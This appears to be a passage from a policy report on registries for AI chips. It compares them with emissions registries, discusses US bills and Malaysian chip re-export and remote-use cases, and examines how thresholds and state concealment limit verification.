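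A chip registry would therefore be safer under an act of Congress that funded it and, unlike the ownership law, allowed few exemptions. S.5054 specifies its thresholds and disclosures in detail, whereas H.R. 9183 names only a broad category of information and gives EPA no extra funds to collect it. S.5054 would also let states receive the reports directly and impose fines, so some enforcement could continue if federal enforcement lapsed.

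A gap in reporting would do more damage to a chip registry than to an emissions registry, because EPA can still compare emissions from the years before and after a gap. If chips were sold twice in an unrecorded year, the regulator would have to reconstruct both sales from companies' own records. The law should require companies to keep those records for years, even if they no longer have to report, and forbid the registry's operator to delete entries.

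### Where the comparison with emissions breaks down

In some respects chips are better suited to a registry than carbon dioxide or methane. They can be counted individually, they have serial numbers, few companies make them, and the buyer and seller each have a record of the sale. But unlike a cement works, a chip can be moved to another country overnight, so its entry can become false the day after it is filed, as can an entry for a company's owner.

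Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that some parties had rented space in local data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them. A working registry could have caught this, because an inspector could have used the landlord's list of tenants and the importer's declaration to check where the chips should have been and found them missing. The planned Malaysian law would cover only chips under US export controls, and the government does not expect to present a bill until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

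Remote use is harder to detect. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company, operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba at a data centre in the state of Johor (cited in Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). If the allegation is true, a registry could have recorded the owner and location of every chip correctly without showing who was using them.

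Speedmatrix belongs to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that allegedly helped supply restricted chips to China. Megaspeed says it takes its obligations under US export controls "extremely seriously", according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. The US added Megaspeed to the Entity List only in November 2026. A registry might have given the agents evidence sooner, but it could not have made anyone act on that evidence.

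Recording large cloud customers would cover some remote use. But a customer could rent from several providers and stay below the reporting threshold at each, and a landlord who rents out only space and power may not know who uses its tenants' chips. The registry would have to add up each customer's rentals across providers and countries, which requires knowing who controls the customer. That part would probably be no more accurate than the ownership registers.

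How much error a registry can tolerate also depends on its purpose. A national emissions total that misses 5% is still good enough for most uses, but a registry that misses 5% of 10 million chips leaves out 500,000, enough for five clusters of 100,000. As with owners' names, errors at different companies would not cancel out.

A chip becomes more useful over time as programmers find ways to train the same model with less computing, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect every year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed falls about threefold a year. On that estimate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. A threshold that covered every worrying site when the law passed might miss many such sites within a few years, so the regulator would need the power to lower it.

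All the programmes in the earlier sections assume that the government, or at least some part of it, wants accurate figures. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers governments determined to hide their computing from each other. Such a government could control the electricity data, the customs records and the auditors, so none of them would be independent. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a site with 5,000 AI chips if it had the chips. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres.

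Factory records would be outside the control of the government hiding chips only while it had to buy them abroad. If it made its own, other countries would have to depend on inspectors, intelligence agencies and people willing to talk. Baker and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers and interviewing staff, neither of which needs new technology. The success of these methods would depend on how many people knew about the hidden chips and how loyal they were to the government.
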